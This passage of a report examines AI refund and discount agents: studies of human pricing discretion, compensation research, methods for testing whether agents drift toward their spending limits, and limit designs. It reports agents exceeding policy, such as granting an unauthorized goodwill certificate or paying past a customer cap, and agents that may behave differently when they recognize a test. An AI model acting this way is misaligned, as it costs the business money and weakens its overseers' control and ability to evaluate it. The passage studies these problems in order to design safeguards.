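Companies let staff decide on discounts and refunds long before they let software do so. Ng and colleagues did not have employees handle the ServiceBench complaints, and studies of human staff used other tasks, so nobody can directly compare the amounts that people and agents give away. Those studies still help explain why people with discretion give away too much, and some of the reasons may apply to agents.

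### Salespeople's discounts

In 1979, Stephenson, Cron and Frazier compared hospital-supply companies that allowed their salespeople no discounts, companies that allowed discounts up to a set percentage, and companies that left the price to the salesperson. Gangadhar reports in *Effectiveness of Price Delegation* that they mailed 220 questionnaires and got about half back. Joseph (2001) recounts in *On the Optimality of Delegating Pricing Authority to the Sales Force* that the companies that gave salespeople the least authority over prices had the highest gross margins. The pattern was similar for profit after paying the salespeople.

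This was surprising because the industry paid commission on gross margin (the price minus the cost of the goods), which should discourage needless discounts. Suppose an item costs the company $80 and lists for $100, and the salesperson has a 30% chance of selling it at $100. She could offer it for $90 instead. The last two columns show how likely a sale at $90 must be for the discount to benefit her or the company.

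| Commission | She earns at $100 | She earns at $90 | Chance needed to benefit her | Chance needed to benefit the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of revenue | $5.00 | $4.50 | 33% | 82% |
| 25% of margin | $5.00 | $2.50 | 60% | 60% |

A salesperson paid a commission on revenue gains from many discounts that cost the company money. The salespeople in the 1979 study were paid on margin, which matches their interests to the company's, so a badly designed commission can't explain the result.

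Joseph's explanation draws on a complaint from sales managers that salespeople with freedom over prices cut the price instead of putting effort into the sale. Joseph's model applies this to the search for customers. Suppose target customers would pay $800 to $1,800 for a product and other people would pay $0 to $1,000, with all amounts in each range equally likely. A salesperson on 20% commission visits 100 people and charges each buyer the most that person would pay. The product costs nothing to make. In the last two rows, finding target customers takes twice as much effort.

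| Effort of finding target customers | Lowest price allowed | Target customers among the 100 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 80 | $114,000 |
| Low | $600 | 98 | $128,000 |
| High | None | 40 | $82,000 |
| High | $600 | 49 | $80,000 |

The minimum price makes the salesperson put more effort into finding target customers, because she can no longer sell cheaply to whoever she happens to visit. The extra target customers she finds more than make up for the lost sales only in markets where searching is easy, so a limit raises profit only in those markets.

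The 1979 survey's finding may also have a simpler explanation. A company with a popular product needs few discounts, so it can both forbid them and earn high margins.

### When freedom over prices pays off

The main argument for letting salespeople set prices is that they know more about their customers than head office does. Lal showed in 1986 that delegating pricing can be more profitable when salespeople know more, but has no advantage when head office knows just as much. Mishra and Prasad (2004), in *Centralized Pricing Versus Delegating Pricing to the Salesforce Under Information Asymmetry*, replied that a company can sometimes design a contract that gets salespeople to reveal what they know, so that head office can set prices at least as profitably itself.

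A later survey of 181 German makers of machinery and electrical equipment, *Delegation of pricing authority to the sales force* (Frenzen, Hansen and colleagues, 2010), fits Lal's argument. Companies that gave salespeople more freedom over prices performed better, especially when the market was uncertain or the salespeople knew more about customers than their managers did. As with the 1979 survey, a weakness is that this link may exist because successful companies trust their salespeople more.

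Gangadhar's field experiment covered 15,746 sales at two Indian vehicle dealerships over five years. One kept central pricing, while the other let its salespeople grant discounts from the third year. Sales and gross profit rose at the second dealership compared with the first, and its salespeople earned more. But they paid for the discounts out of their own commission on extras such as insurance and accessories, and could give away no more than they had earned on these that month. A salesperson who bears the whole cost of a discount but gets only part of the profit has good reason to discount sparingly. The dealership introduced this commission at the same time as the pricing authority, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

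For a support agent, Lal's condition means that discretion is useful only if the agent learns something about the case that the company couldn't have put in a rule. An agent that offers a voucher after hearing a fifth of the facts, as Qwen3-32B did in ServiceBench, gives up most of that advantage. The company can also read the agent's whole conversation, which it usually can't do with a salesperson's visit, so it has less need to let the agent choose the amount. The agent could collect the facts, and the company could use a formula to calculate the amount from them.

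### How much satisfaction does money buy?

*A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses* (Gelbrich and Roschk, 2011) combined 87 studies with a total sample of 28,826. It compared compensation with considerate employee behaviour, such as listening and explaining, and with quick, easy procedures. The table shows correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

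| Company's response | Satisfaction with the complaint handling | Overall satisfaction with the company | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Considerate employees | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Quick, easy procedures | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Compensation had the strongest link with how customers felt about the complaint itself. The three links with loyalty were too similar in strength to rank. Gelbrich and Roschk counted apologies as a form of compensation, so their study can't show how much an apology contributes by itself. They also combined speed with other features of the procedure, such as how easy it was to complain.

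Satisfaction with complaint handling also depended on the type of complaint. When customers had lost money, what mattered most was whether the outcome seemed fair, and considerate treatment had no measurable additional effect. When they hadn't lost money, the outcome mattered less and considerate treatment made a difference. This comparison uses only 13 samples, but it suggests that a customer whose grinder came late without costing her anything might value a good explanation more than someone who had to hire a replacement would.

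Extra compensation adds less to customer satisfaction as the amount grows. *Do Complainants Appreciate Overcompensation?* (Gelbrich and Roschk, 2011), another meta-analysis, covering 17 experiments, found that refunds beyond the purchase price added much less to satisfaction with the complaint handling than compensation up to that price. The difference was small for overall satisfaction with the company. *How a firm's best versus normal customers react to compensation* (Gelbrich, Gäthke and Grégoire, 2016) tested eleven amounts, from nothing to twice the loss, in a hotel setting. Satisfaction levelled off as the amounts rose, though less sharply among customers with a strong relationship to the hotel.

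Very large payments might put customers off. In *How much compensation is too much?*, Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2017) asked 192 people to imagine returning a broken $100 vacuum cleaner. Each person read about one payment and rated their loyalty to the shop from 1 to 7.

| Payment | Average loyalty |
|---|---|
| $100 | 4.4 |
| $150 | 5.3 |
| $300 | 5.7 |
| $500 | 5.2 |

All three larger payments did better than the plain refund, but the differences among them could have been due to chance. In three further studies, in which each participant compared several amounts, loyalty peaked at 140%, 168% and 146% of the price. In the study with the widest range, loyalty was no higher at 250% than at 100%, and about 18% of participants disliked any payment above the price.

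Haesevoets and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't pay more than 150% of the price. The most profitable amount is probably lower, because the loyalty ratings don't include what the payments cost the shop. The studies also used imaginary purchases that customers returned, so the percentages don't apply directly to a late parcel that the customer keeps.

Real customers usually see only one offer, as in the first study, where a $500 payment earned about the same loyalty as $150. So customer ratings would give a company little warning that its agent was paying too much.

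### Purchases just below the approval limit

An approval limit can change what people spend even when nobody exceeds it. US federal buying officers can use simpler procedures for contracts up to a certain value. Larger contracts bring more rules and oversight. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2019) examined contracts from 2006 to 2016 and found a spike in contracts just below the limit and a sharp drop just above it.

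The government raised the limit from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2011. Carril estimates that this led to more than 4,000 additional contracts and $546 million of additional spending a year. The extra spending was about 9% of the total for contracts between $50,000 and $300,000.

Much of the spike just below the limit came from officers reducing some contracts that would have been slightly above it, rather than from spending drifting up toward the limit, which would look similar. The extra rules also discouraged other purchases altogether. Several checks suggested that officers weren't just splitting large contracts into smaller ones.

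A support agent with a $200 limit could produce a similar spike by paying $200 when a case calls for $230, to avoid asking a supervisor, or by paying $200 when a case calls for $15. The first resembles the partial refunds that some agents sent in the test by Stettler and colleagues. The shop can't tell the two apart by counting payments of exactly $200, so a clustering test, described in the next section, also has to compare each payment with what the case called for.

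Avoiding approval isn't always wasteful. In Carril's data, contracts under the stricter rules performed worse on measures such as delays and cost overruns. Studies in Europe have found more signs of abuse:

- In the Czech Republic, a reform let public bodies choose which companies could bid for contracts below certain values. Palguta and Pertold (2017) found that contracts then clustered below those values, and that the manipulated ones were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners.
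- Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that greater discretion in Hungary raised prices and led officials to choose less productive contractors.
- In Italy, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found clustering in administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected ones. Fewer companies bid for the manipulated contracts, but some other outcomes improved.

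These findings can all be correct if discretion works well only when officials want what their employer wants. Carril estimates that the officials behind more than 82% of the American transactions did. A language model agent has no secret stake in a supplier, but a customer can cause the same kind of loss by persuading it to make an unjustified payment.

### Budgets that expire

Many government agencies lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the financial year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week during the rest of it. The study covered 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009, and the last week accounted for 8.7% of spending, according to NBER's *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules*.

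Among 686 large computing projects worth $130 billion in total, those bought in the last week of the fiscal year were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to get a below-average quality score.

The Justice Department could carry over some unspent money for computing projects but not for other purchases. It spent 3.4% of its annual computing money in the last week of the year, compared with 9.3% of its other money. This suggests that the rush to spend at the end of the year happened largely because unspent money would expire, although the evidence comes from only one department.

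Liebman and Mahoney explain the rush without assuming that officials are selfish or careless. Agencies don't know what they will need, so they save money for emergencies early in the year. If no emergency comes, they spend the rest on whatever is available. An agent with a monthly goodwill budget could do the same, giving a customer $15 on the 3rd and $150 for the same complaint on the 30th. The usual limit per case gives the agent no reason to save, because money it doesn't give one customer can't go to the next.

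### Which causes apply to an agent?

Poor information about costs is at least as much a problem for agents as for people. A salesperson usually has some idea of what the goods cost, but the Project Vend agent had none when it priced its metal cubes. Giving an agent these figures is easy, but the agent still has to take them into account.

Agents can also be given badly chosen targets. Gangadhar cites Larkin's study of 7,912 deals, in which salespeople with freedom over prices discounted too much when their rewards didn't rise in step with sales. A company could create a similar problem by tuning its agent to reach a satisfaction score of 90, since a voucher that raises a customer's score from 89 to 90 would count for more than one that raises it from 70 to 80.

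Paying a language model agent a commission on the margin would do nothing, because the agent doesn't keep any of the money. The company would instead have to include the cost of discounts in the agent's instructions or in the score it uses to train the agent.

Employees may discount to save the effort of selling. Agents are less likely to have this motive, since they don't get tired of asking questions. Some still offer money before investigating, but their training is a more plausible cause. So an instruction to ask about the problem first may be easier to enforce with an agent than with a busy employee.

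Fear of dismissal probably makes some employees careful with their employer's money, and others too quick to placate a customer who might complain to their manager. None of these studies measured either effect. An agent can't lose its livelihood, so a company shouldn't count on that fear to keep payments down.

Employees also differ from one another. If one of twenty clerks gives $200 to everyone who complains, the manager can compare that clerk with the other nineteen. When one agent handles every complaint, the same habit affects every customer who complains, and the company has no one else doing the job to compare the agent with.

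## How can one measure whether an agent drifts toward its limit?

A company that uses one agent for every complaint can still test for drift by giving the agent the same complaints and changing only its limit. If the agent grants larger amounts when the limit is higher, the limit is influencing its decisions.

### Varying only the limit

The tester runs the same set of complaints, from late parcels to ruined weddings, under limits of $50, $100, $200 and $400. The tester randomly assigns one of these limits to each conversation and keeps the rest of the instructions identical.

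In half of the conversations, the agent isn't told its limit, but the refund tool still rejects anything above it. The tester records the first amount the agent tries to pay, because a rejection would reveal that a limit exists. Suppose the agent pays $83 on average when it knows it may spend $400, but its first attempts average $40 when it hasn't been told of a limit. Then stating the limit roughly doubled the payments. If both averages are $83, the payments reflect the agent's general generosity rather than the stated limit.

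The tester also varies the goal, using instructions that stress customer satisfaction, cost, or both. If grants rise with the limit only when the instructions stress satisfaction alone, rewriting the instructions may solve the problem. If grants rise with the limit under all three versions, the agent may be anchoring on the limit or taking it as a clue to what is normal. Adding an irrelevant $500 figure to the instructions, or a note that most apologies cost about $15, can help separate these two explanations.

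### What to record

The invented agent below handled 400 complaints under each ceiling.

| Ceiling | Complaints with any grant | Average grant | Complaints paid exactly the ceiling | Average ceiling use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 60% | $30 | 60% | 60% |
| $100 | 60% | $41 | 22% | 41% |
| $200 | 60% | $58 | 17% | 29% |
| $400 | 60% | $83 | 12.5% | 21% |

The agent paid equally often under every ceiling, so the higher averages come entirely from larger grants. Ceiling use is misleading here, since it falls by two thirds while the cost per complaint nearly triples. A better summary is the extra amount granted for each extra dollar permitted:

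(83 − 30) ÷ (400 − 50) = 53 ÷ 350 ≈ 0.15

One can measure drift by how much more an agent grants for each extra dollar its limit permits. An agent whose grants don't depend on its limit would score 0, and one that always pays the maximum would score 1. This agent grants about 15 cents more per extra dollar, so raising the limit from $50 to $400 would cost an additional $530,000 over 10,000 complaints. The increase is 22 cents per dollar between limits of $50 and $100, but only about 12 cents between $200 and $400.

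### When a low limit cuts off large grants

The 15-cent increase may not be drift. An agent that thinks a ruined wedding deserves $400 can pay only $50 under the lowest limit, so its average payment rises with the limit even if its judgment never changes.

To correct for this, the tester counts every grant above $50 made under the $400 ceiling as $50, then compares the new average with the average under the $50 ceiling. The agent in the table paid $400 in 50 complaints, $200 in 18, $100 in 20, $50 in 152 and nothing in 160. With the larger grants reduced, 240 complaints count as $50 each, which gives an average of $30. The agent also averaged $30 under the $50 ceiling, so there is no sign of drift.

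Suppose another agent has the same four averages, but under the $400 ceiling it paid $165 each on 80 complaints, $100 each on another 80, $60 each on 200 and nothing on 40.

| Ceiling | Average actually paid, both agents | Steady agent's $400 grants, truncated at this ceiling | Drifting agent's $400 grants, truncated at this ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $30 | $30 | $45 |
| $100 | $41 | $41 | $70 |
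| $200 | $58 | $58 | $83 |

If the drifting agent's grants under the higher limit were capped at $50, they would average $45, but under the $50 limit it paid an average of only $30. The higher limit therefore raised even the part of its grants below $50. Both agents score 15 cents per dollar, so only the truncated averages distinguish them.

The comparison can still go wrong if an agent with a $50 limit wants to pay $80 and asks a supervisor or pays nothing. This would lower the average under the $50 limit and look like drift, so the tester should also record requests for approval. An agent can also pass the test without its grants being reasonable, since the steady agent may have been wrong to pay $400 in any of those 50 complaints.

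### How many conversations it takes

Grants vary from one complaint to the next, so a small experiment can produce a difference by chance. Suppose their standard deviation, a measure of this spread, is $45. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $10, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. These two choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the number of complaints per group:

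2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 45² ÷ 10² ≈ 318

Testing four ceilings, each either known to the agent or hidden from it, under three sets of instructions takes 24 groups of 318 conversations, or 7,632 in total. Running each complaint under every ceiling reduces the number of conversations needed, because differences between complaints then affect the comparison less. If the grants for the same complaint under two ceilings have a correlation of 0.6, about 127 complaints are enough to compare those ceilings.

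The $45 is only a starting guess and should be replaced with a figure from a pilot. Grants vary more under a higher ceiling. For the steady agent, the standard deviation of grants is about $24 under the $50 ceiling and $128 under the $400 ceiling, so detecting a $10 difference between the average grants under the two ceilings would take about 1,330 complaints per group. If grants are truncated at $50, the standard deviation can't exceed $25, and about 100 complaints per group are enough.

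Running one complaint four times provides less information than running four different complaints once each. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* accounts for this in its test of coding agents by grouping runs by task when it calculates the margin of error.

### The closest published experiments

A search of research papers found no study that varies only a stated refund or discount limit, although companies may have run such tests privately.

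Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, kept the limits fixed and varied the pressure on the agents. In each run, a simulated customer took five problems to five service agents and tried to get compensation from each without mentioning earlier payments. An agent could pay up to $20 without approval. Company policy capped the customer's total at $40 a quarter, but nothing enforced the cap. To apply strong pressure, the researchers gave the agents more demanding instructions, a performance dashboard with consequences, and warnings from a manager.

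Across 60 runs with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.3, customers received an average of $62.83 from 3.70 agents under mild pressure and $71.96 from 3.93 agents under strong pressure. That works out to about $17 and $18 per paying agent, or roughly 85% and 92% of the $20 limit. Yet paying more than $15 never improved an agent's satisfaction score. This looks like drift toward the limit, but only a run with a different limit could confirm it.

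In *SmartSalesBench*, Teja, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave five simulated phone sellers maximum discounts of 1,000 to 5,000 rupees. The sellers also had different jobs and sales tactics. The published results cover sales but not the discounts granted. In one experiment, a manager with the 5,000-rupee limit took over when a customer showed little interest. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, 25.4% of these conversations ended in a sale, compared with 24.2% in the standard version.

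The budget experiments described earlier did vary a limit, but it applied to purchases and research costs. The spending figures from *EcoAgent-Bench* work out to about 14 more units spent for every 100 added to the budget for GPT-5.4, 18 for Claude Sonnet and 34 for Gemini. The smaller budgets couldn't cover the most expensive research tool, so part of this increase may be due to cut-off, as in the bargaining tests by Zhu and colleagues.

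### What could distort the result

Simulated customers are easier to deal with than human ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people playing the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human customers, the best model scored 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. The models were more cooperative and gave more information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change approach quietly instead of objecting.

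The experiment could understate drift if a customer accepts the first $30 from an agent that would have gone to $400. Simulated customers also make mistakes. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports an error rate of 40% for simulated retail customers and 16% in a telecoms test, where simulated phones restricted what the customers could do.

Comparing averages largely cancels out errors that are equally common under every ceiling, but not errors that depend on the size of the offer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The tester should therefore repeat the experiment with at least two different customer models and have people play the customer in a sample of conversations.

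Model judges can be lenient. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, a human reviewer disagreed with the judge on eight of 96 answers, and the judge had accepted all eight. Measuring the amounts paid doesn't require a judge, because they can be taken from the payment records, as in the study by Ma and colleagues. A judge may still be useful for estimating what each complaint deserved, but it shouldn't see the payment or the ceiling, since either could influence its estimate.

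Small changes in wording can look like an effect of the limit. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, coding agents under an enforced cap repaired 53.5% of faulty programs when their instructions didn't mention the cap, 57.9% when they did, and 60.7% when they had an unrelated sentence of similar length instead. The improvement from mentioning the cap may therefore not have come from knowing the budget. To control for this, the hidden-limit conversations need a neutral sentence in place of the one about the limit, and each goal needs several phrasings.

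That unrelated sentence described the task as part of a batch of automated evaluations, so the agents may have acted differently because they knew it was a test. A refund agent that recognizes a test might spend more carefully under every ceiling, which would hide drift. Researchers can check for this by announcing the test in a random half of the conversations. If the announcement changes the payments, the results are a poor guide to how the agent treats real customers. If it doesn't, the agent may still have recognized the test without the announcement, so researchers also need to compare the results with real payments.

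### Checking live logs

A shop can look for drift in its agent's past payments if the log records the limit and instructions in force, the model version, what the customer asked for and every offer.

The simplest check is to look for payments clustered at the limit, as with the human buying officers in the previous section. Suppose the limit is $200 and the log contains 40 payments between $180 and $199.99 and 300 of exactly $200. The agent may have chosen $200 for some of the 300 because it is a round number. A limit of $185 would make the check more reliable, because an agent has little other reason to choose that amount.

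Reviewers can check whether the complaints justified $200 by reading 100 of them without seeing the payment and deciding what they would have paid. If they would have paid at least $200 in 30 cases and an average of $60 in the other 70, the agent overpaid by $9,800 of the $20,000 it spent. Reviewers should also check some small payments and refusals, since an agent can be too generous to some customers and too strict with others.

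A change in the limit provides a natural experiment. Suppose the shop lowers the limit from $200 to $100 on 1 March. February's payments, truncated at $100, average $40, and March's average $34. The new limit might explain the $6 fall, but so might milder complaints or a model update. If the shop keeps the old limit for a random half of its customers in March, and their average, also truncated at $100, falls from $40 to $38, the new limit probably explains about $4 of the $6 fall.

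The shop should then compare repeat complaints, disputed card payments and later orders between the two groups. If these are about the same, the larger payments achieved little. Repeat complaints are harder to interpret than the other two measures, since a customer may complain again because the problem remains or because the last complaint brought a generous payment. The shop should therefore count complaints about unresolved problems separately from new ones.

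An audit should also add up the payments to each customer. In one run by Ma and colleagues, payments of $15, $20 and $5 had used up the $40 quarterly cap. Two more agents looked up the total and paid another $10 and $15. Every payment was within the $20 limit per payment, so an audit of individual payments would have found no breach.

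## How should the limits be set and enforced?

A shop whose agent pays customers $200 when a coffee grinder arrives late can lower the agent's limit to $50, but then the agent can't do much for a customer whose wedding clothes arrive a day late. The shop could instead set amounts by formula, make the agent ask before making larger payments, tie payments to evidence, cap the total across cases, or keep the limit out of the agent's instructions.

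### Compensation by formula

The airline in the τ²-Bench customer service test gives its agent almost no choice in how much compensation to offer. The agent may offer a certificate worth $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 per passenger for a delayed one. It must confirm the facts first, and it may not bring up compensation unless the customer asks. Only silver and gold members, business-class passengers and people with travel insurance qualify.

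Under these rules, three eligible passengers get $300 for a cancelled flight, however angry they are. Because the amount is fixed, the agent can't drift toward a maximum, and the airline can predict its costs. But a passenger gets the same amount whether the cancellation delays them by an hour or makes them miss a funeral.

A badly written formula can also deny compensation to people who deserve it. The τ²-Bench rule allows compensation for a delay only if the customer wants to change or cancel the reservation. *PolicyBank* (2026) treats this condition as a mistake, because customers who keep their booking suffer the same delay and get nothing. The benchmark's answer key includes compensation for these customers despite the rule.

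*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how agents handled two of these cases. In one, agents using GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and a Mistral model issued no certificate in 10 of 12 runs, although four of those 10 runs ended in tool errors. In the other, GPT-5 once changed the customer's flights because it thought the rule required this, then issued a certificate for $150, the amount in the answer key. A human clerk with some discretion might have paid the $150 without changing the flights.

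Writing a formula into the instructions doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports that an agent offered a silver member a $100 certificate "as a gesture of goodwill", although the airline's policy contained no such benefit. The conversation ended before the agent issued the certificate, and the test gave the agent full marks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that τ²-Bench checks the criteria for each task, such as the final state of the database, not the whole policy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows its compensation rules.

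A company can enforce some of the rules in code. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a language model translated the airline's policy into 16 rules that block forbidden actions before they reach the booking system. The rules passed 32 of 33 hand-written checks. In the other, they missed a ban on paying for flight changes with a travel certificate, so a company would need to test such a translation before relying on it.

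Other rules depend on the conversation. A refund tool can't check whether the customer asked for compensation or the agent offered it unprompted. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a second model to check the conversation against the policy and a checklist generated from it. The checklist was sometimes too strict, such as when it required customers to supply their reservation number even though the policy allows the agent to look it up.

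### When code sets the price

A formula can also make the offers in a negotiation. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, designed one for freight brokers, who hire trucking companies (carriers) to move loads. Code calculates every offer, and a language model, if the broker uses one, only puts it into words. The broker starts near a minimum rate and moves toward a target over as many as ten rounds:

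offer in round t = minimum + (t/10)^(1/β) × (target − minimum)

The value of β sets how quickly the broker concedes. To calculate it, the gap between the minimum and the target is expressed as a percentage of the minimum, and 3 is divided by that percentage. The table shows the offer in round five for a load with a minimum rate of $2,000.

| Target | Gap | β | Offer in round 5 | Share of the gap conceded |
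|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,020 | 1% | 3 | $2,016 | 79% |
| $2,060 | 3% | 1 | $2,030 | 50% |
| $2,150 | 7.5% | 0.4 | $2,027 | 18% |

The broker bargains harder and settles more slowly when it has more to gain from holding out. Its formula uses the maximum rate only when there is no target, so raising the maximum from $2,200 to $2,500 would not change any offer if the target stayed the same. A shop could similarly give its refund agent a usual amount, such as $15, separate from the $200 ceiling.

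The target may change during a negotiation, such as when fuel prices jump. Recalculating the offer could then make the broker bid less than it did a round earlier, which carriers take as bad faith. To prevent this, the broker repeats its last offer if that offer is above the new target. Otherwise, the code finds the point on the new curve that matches the last offer, rounding up if necessary, and continues from there.

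Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model that chose its own offers. They tested both against the same five types of scripted carrier.

| Result | Formula | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Average savings in completed deals, as a share of the price range | 69% | 64% |
| Times the broker lowered its offer, per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |
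| Deals with carriers that barely moved | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| Deals with carriers that opened high and made one large cut | 24.4% | 60.9% |

The difference in the overall deal rate could be due to chance, but the difference in savings probably isn't. But the savings figures leave out failed negotiations, and the formula failed more often with the toughest carriers. If failed negotiations count as zero savings, the formula saved about 44% of the range and the model about 45%. The formula's main advantages are therefore that it is cheap and predictable and never withdraws an offer.

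The comparison might have a different result with another model or other instructions. GPT-OSS 20B was told that losing a load costs more than paying slightly too much, and was deliberately given no rule against lowering an offer.

The formula is independent of pressure, so a carrier can't get a higher rate by inventing a story. But it also doesn't respond to evidence. A carrier with a genuine reason for a higher rate, such as a road closure that adds 100 miles, can't change the offer unless someone updates the target.

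The formula can also reveal the broker's target. With a target of $2,060, the offers rise by $6 a round, so a carrier who knows about the ten-round limit can work out the last offer after seeing two. None of the scripted carriers was designed to do this. In a further test against carriers played by language models, a broker using the formula closed 75.8% of negotiations. The broker's messages came from templates, so it is unclear whether a model that words the offers would give away the target.

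### Limits the agent can't see

An agent can't reveal or give away a limit it doesn't know. *ACE* (Shea, Kallala and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of this idea in a negotiation coach where GPT-4 played a car seller. GPT-4 revealed too much when it had the full scenario, and even with a summary it dropped to its walk-away price too easily. The researchers therefore gave GPT-4 a stricter temporary limit, which they relaxed over several turns until it matched the real one.

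For the car with a real minimum of $12,000, the software might first tell the agent that the minimum is $13,500, then $12,700, and later $12,000. But a buyer who would pay $12,500 may leave before the limit comes down, and patient buyers learn to wait. The main experiment by Shea and colleagues, with 374 users, tested the coaching but did not measure how much money the temporary limit saved.

A shop can go further by leaving the $200 ceiling out of the agent's instructions and having the refund tool reject larger payments. This removes the number that the agent might anchor on and prevents the agent from disclosing the limit. The code check in Liu's negotiation tests did not prevent disclosure. The experiment in the previous section would show whether hiding the limit lowers payments.

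An agent that can't see its limit might promise a customer $300 before the tool rejects the amount, and the shop might have to honor the promise. The agent should therefore submit an amount to the tool before mentioning it to the customer.

The agent could also find the limit by trial and error. If the tool rejects its requests for $400 and $300 but accepts $200, the agent will end up at the limit. The tool should send a rejected request to a supervisor instead of letting the agent try again with a smaller amount.

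### A lower limit with an ask-first band

Liu and Du (2026), in *LoMASA*, describe an assistant for salespeople who quote prices to business customers. Its rules allow discounts of up to 8%, set a target margin of 15% and a minimum margin of 5%, and charge 6% a year for giving the customer time to pay. A larger discount or a lower margin goes to a manager, whatever the language models recommend. Code calculates the margin:

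financing cost = price × 6% × days of credit ÷ 365

margin = (price − unit cost − financing cost) ÷ price

Suppose a product costs $100 and lists for $117.65, which gives a 15% margin if the customer pays at once, but this customer wants 60 days. The last two columns compare the 8% limit with a stricter one, under which the agent may grant up to 3% on its own and must ask before granting more.

| Discount | Price | Profit per unit | Margin | 8% limit | 3% limit |
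|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $117.65 | $16.49 | 14.0% | Agent decides | Agent decides |
| 3% | $114.12 | $12.99 | 11.4% | Agent decides | Agent decides |
| 5% | $111.77 | $10.67 | 9.5% | Agent decides | Manager decides |
| 8% | $108.24 | $7.17 | 6.6% | Agent decides | Manager decides |
| 10% | $105.89 | $4.84 | 4.6% | Manager decides | Manager decides |

An agent that always grants an 8% discount gives up more than half the profit without breaking a rule. The 15% target doesn't prevent this, because the rules allow a conditional commitment at any margin between 5% and 15%. With the discount, a 1.8% rise in the product's cost before the company buys it would also push the margin below the 5% minimum. At the full list price, the company could absorb a rise of more than 10%.

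To see what the lower limit would change, suppose 100 customers each want one unit. Eighty would pay the list price, and twenty would buy only with an 8% discount.

| What the agent does | Sales | Total profit | Requests to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants everyone 8% | 100 | $717 | 0 |
| Grants everyone 3% and never asks for more | 80 | $1,040 | 0 |
| Grants 3%, but asks for 8% when a customer would otherwise leave | 100 | $1,183 | 20 |
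| Grants 8% only to customers who would otherwise leave | 100 | $1,463 | 0 |

Adding the ask-first band to the lower limit brings in $466 more than granting everyone 8%. That is about $23 per request, so the band is worthwhile if each request costs less than that in staff time and delay. But if the agent asks for 8% for every customer and the manager always agrees, profit falls back to $717 and the manager has handled 100 requests without adding any profit. The agent in the last row earns the most under the looser limit, but it would have to know which customers were bluffing.

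Code can produce drift too. LoMASA's software lists the permitted combinations of discount and payment terms for its second language model and for the notes it sends managers. It ranks the combinations by how close they are to the customer's request and uses margin only to break ties. If the customer in this example asked for 12% off, the top three suggestions would be 8%, 7.5% and 7%. A company that lets code set its prices should check what the code is designed to optimize.

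LoMASA also checks that every number in an outgoing message is one its code calculated or a small count. None of 100 test messages contained an invented number. But the permitted numbers include the company's own limits, so a reply that disclosed the 8% maximum discount to the customer would pass this check.

### Amounts tied to evidence and severity

A shop can keep some flexibility by setting a different range for each kind of complaint. For late orders, it might use these:

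| What the agent has established | What it may grant |
|---|---|
| The order was late, with no other harm | An apology, or up to $15 |
| The delay cost the customer money, and there is a receipt | The amount on the receipt up to $100, plus up to $15 |
| The order missed a wedding or similar event, and the order notes mention the date | Up to $200, after asking a supervisor |

The customer who hired a coffee machine for $40 could get up to $55, and the one who only repeated her demand could get up to $15. The ranges make the agent look for facts before it chooses an amount. Some models in ServiceBench didn't do this. Written procedures alone made those models fairer but didn't reduce their payments, so the refund tool should enforce the range for each category.

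The agent could still drift toward larger concessions by choosing more generous categories for complaints. To check for this, the shop can track the share of complaints in each category and have reviewers classify a sample without seeing the agent's choices. Requiring evidence also hurts honest customers who didn't keep a receipt, so they need a way to reach a person.

Some harm can't be valued from receipts. The Financial Ombudsman's provisional decision *DRN 6165316* proposes £100 for the way a British customer's claim was handled. The ombudsman explains that there were unreasonable delays and that the customer had to ask for updates at an already difficult time. A shop could have its agent record similar reasons before it enters an amount. Reviewers could then compare payments for similar harm, even though no formula produced them.

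### A total budget across cases

A limit per payment doesn't stop a customer from collecting several payments, as the test by Ma and colleagues showed. A refund tool can enforce a limit on each customer's total by adding up earlier payments before approving a new one. That total should include only goodwill payments, because a customer who receives five broken items is owed five refunds.

A shop can also cap the total the agent gives to all customers. A monthly budget of $3,000 limits the damage if something goes wrong, but an agent that pays $200 each time will use it up on the first 15 complaints. Customers who complain later that month get nothing, however serious their problems. Telling the agent how much is left risks the end-of-period spending rush described earlier.

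Releasing the money weekly and carrying over what is left would reduce both problems. The shop could also have a person review the payments if spending reaches $2,000 by the 10th, while the agent continues to handle urgent cases.

### What current products allow

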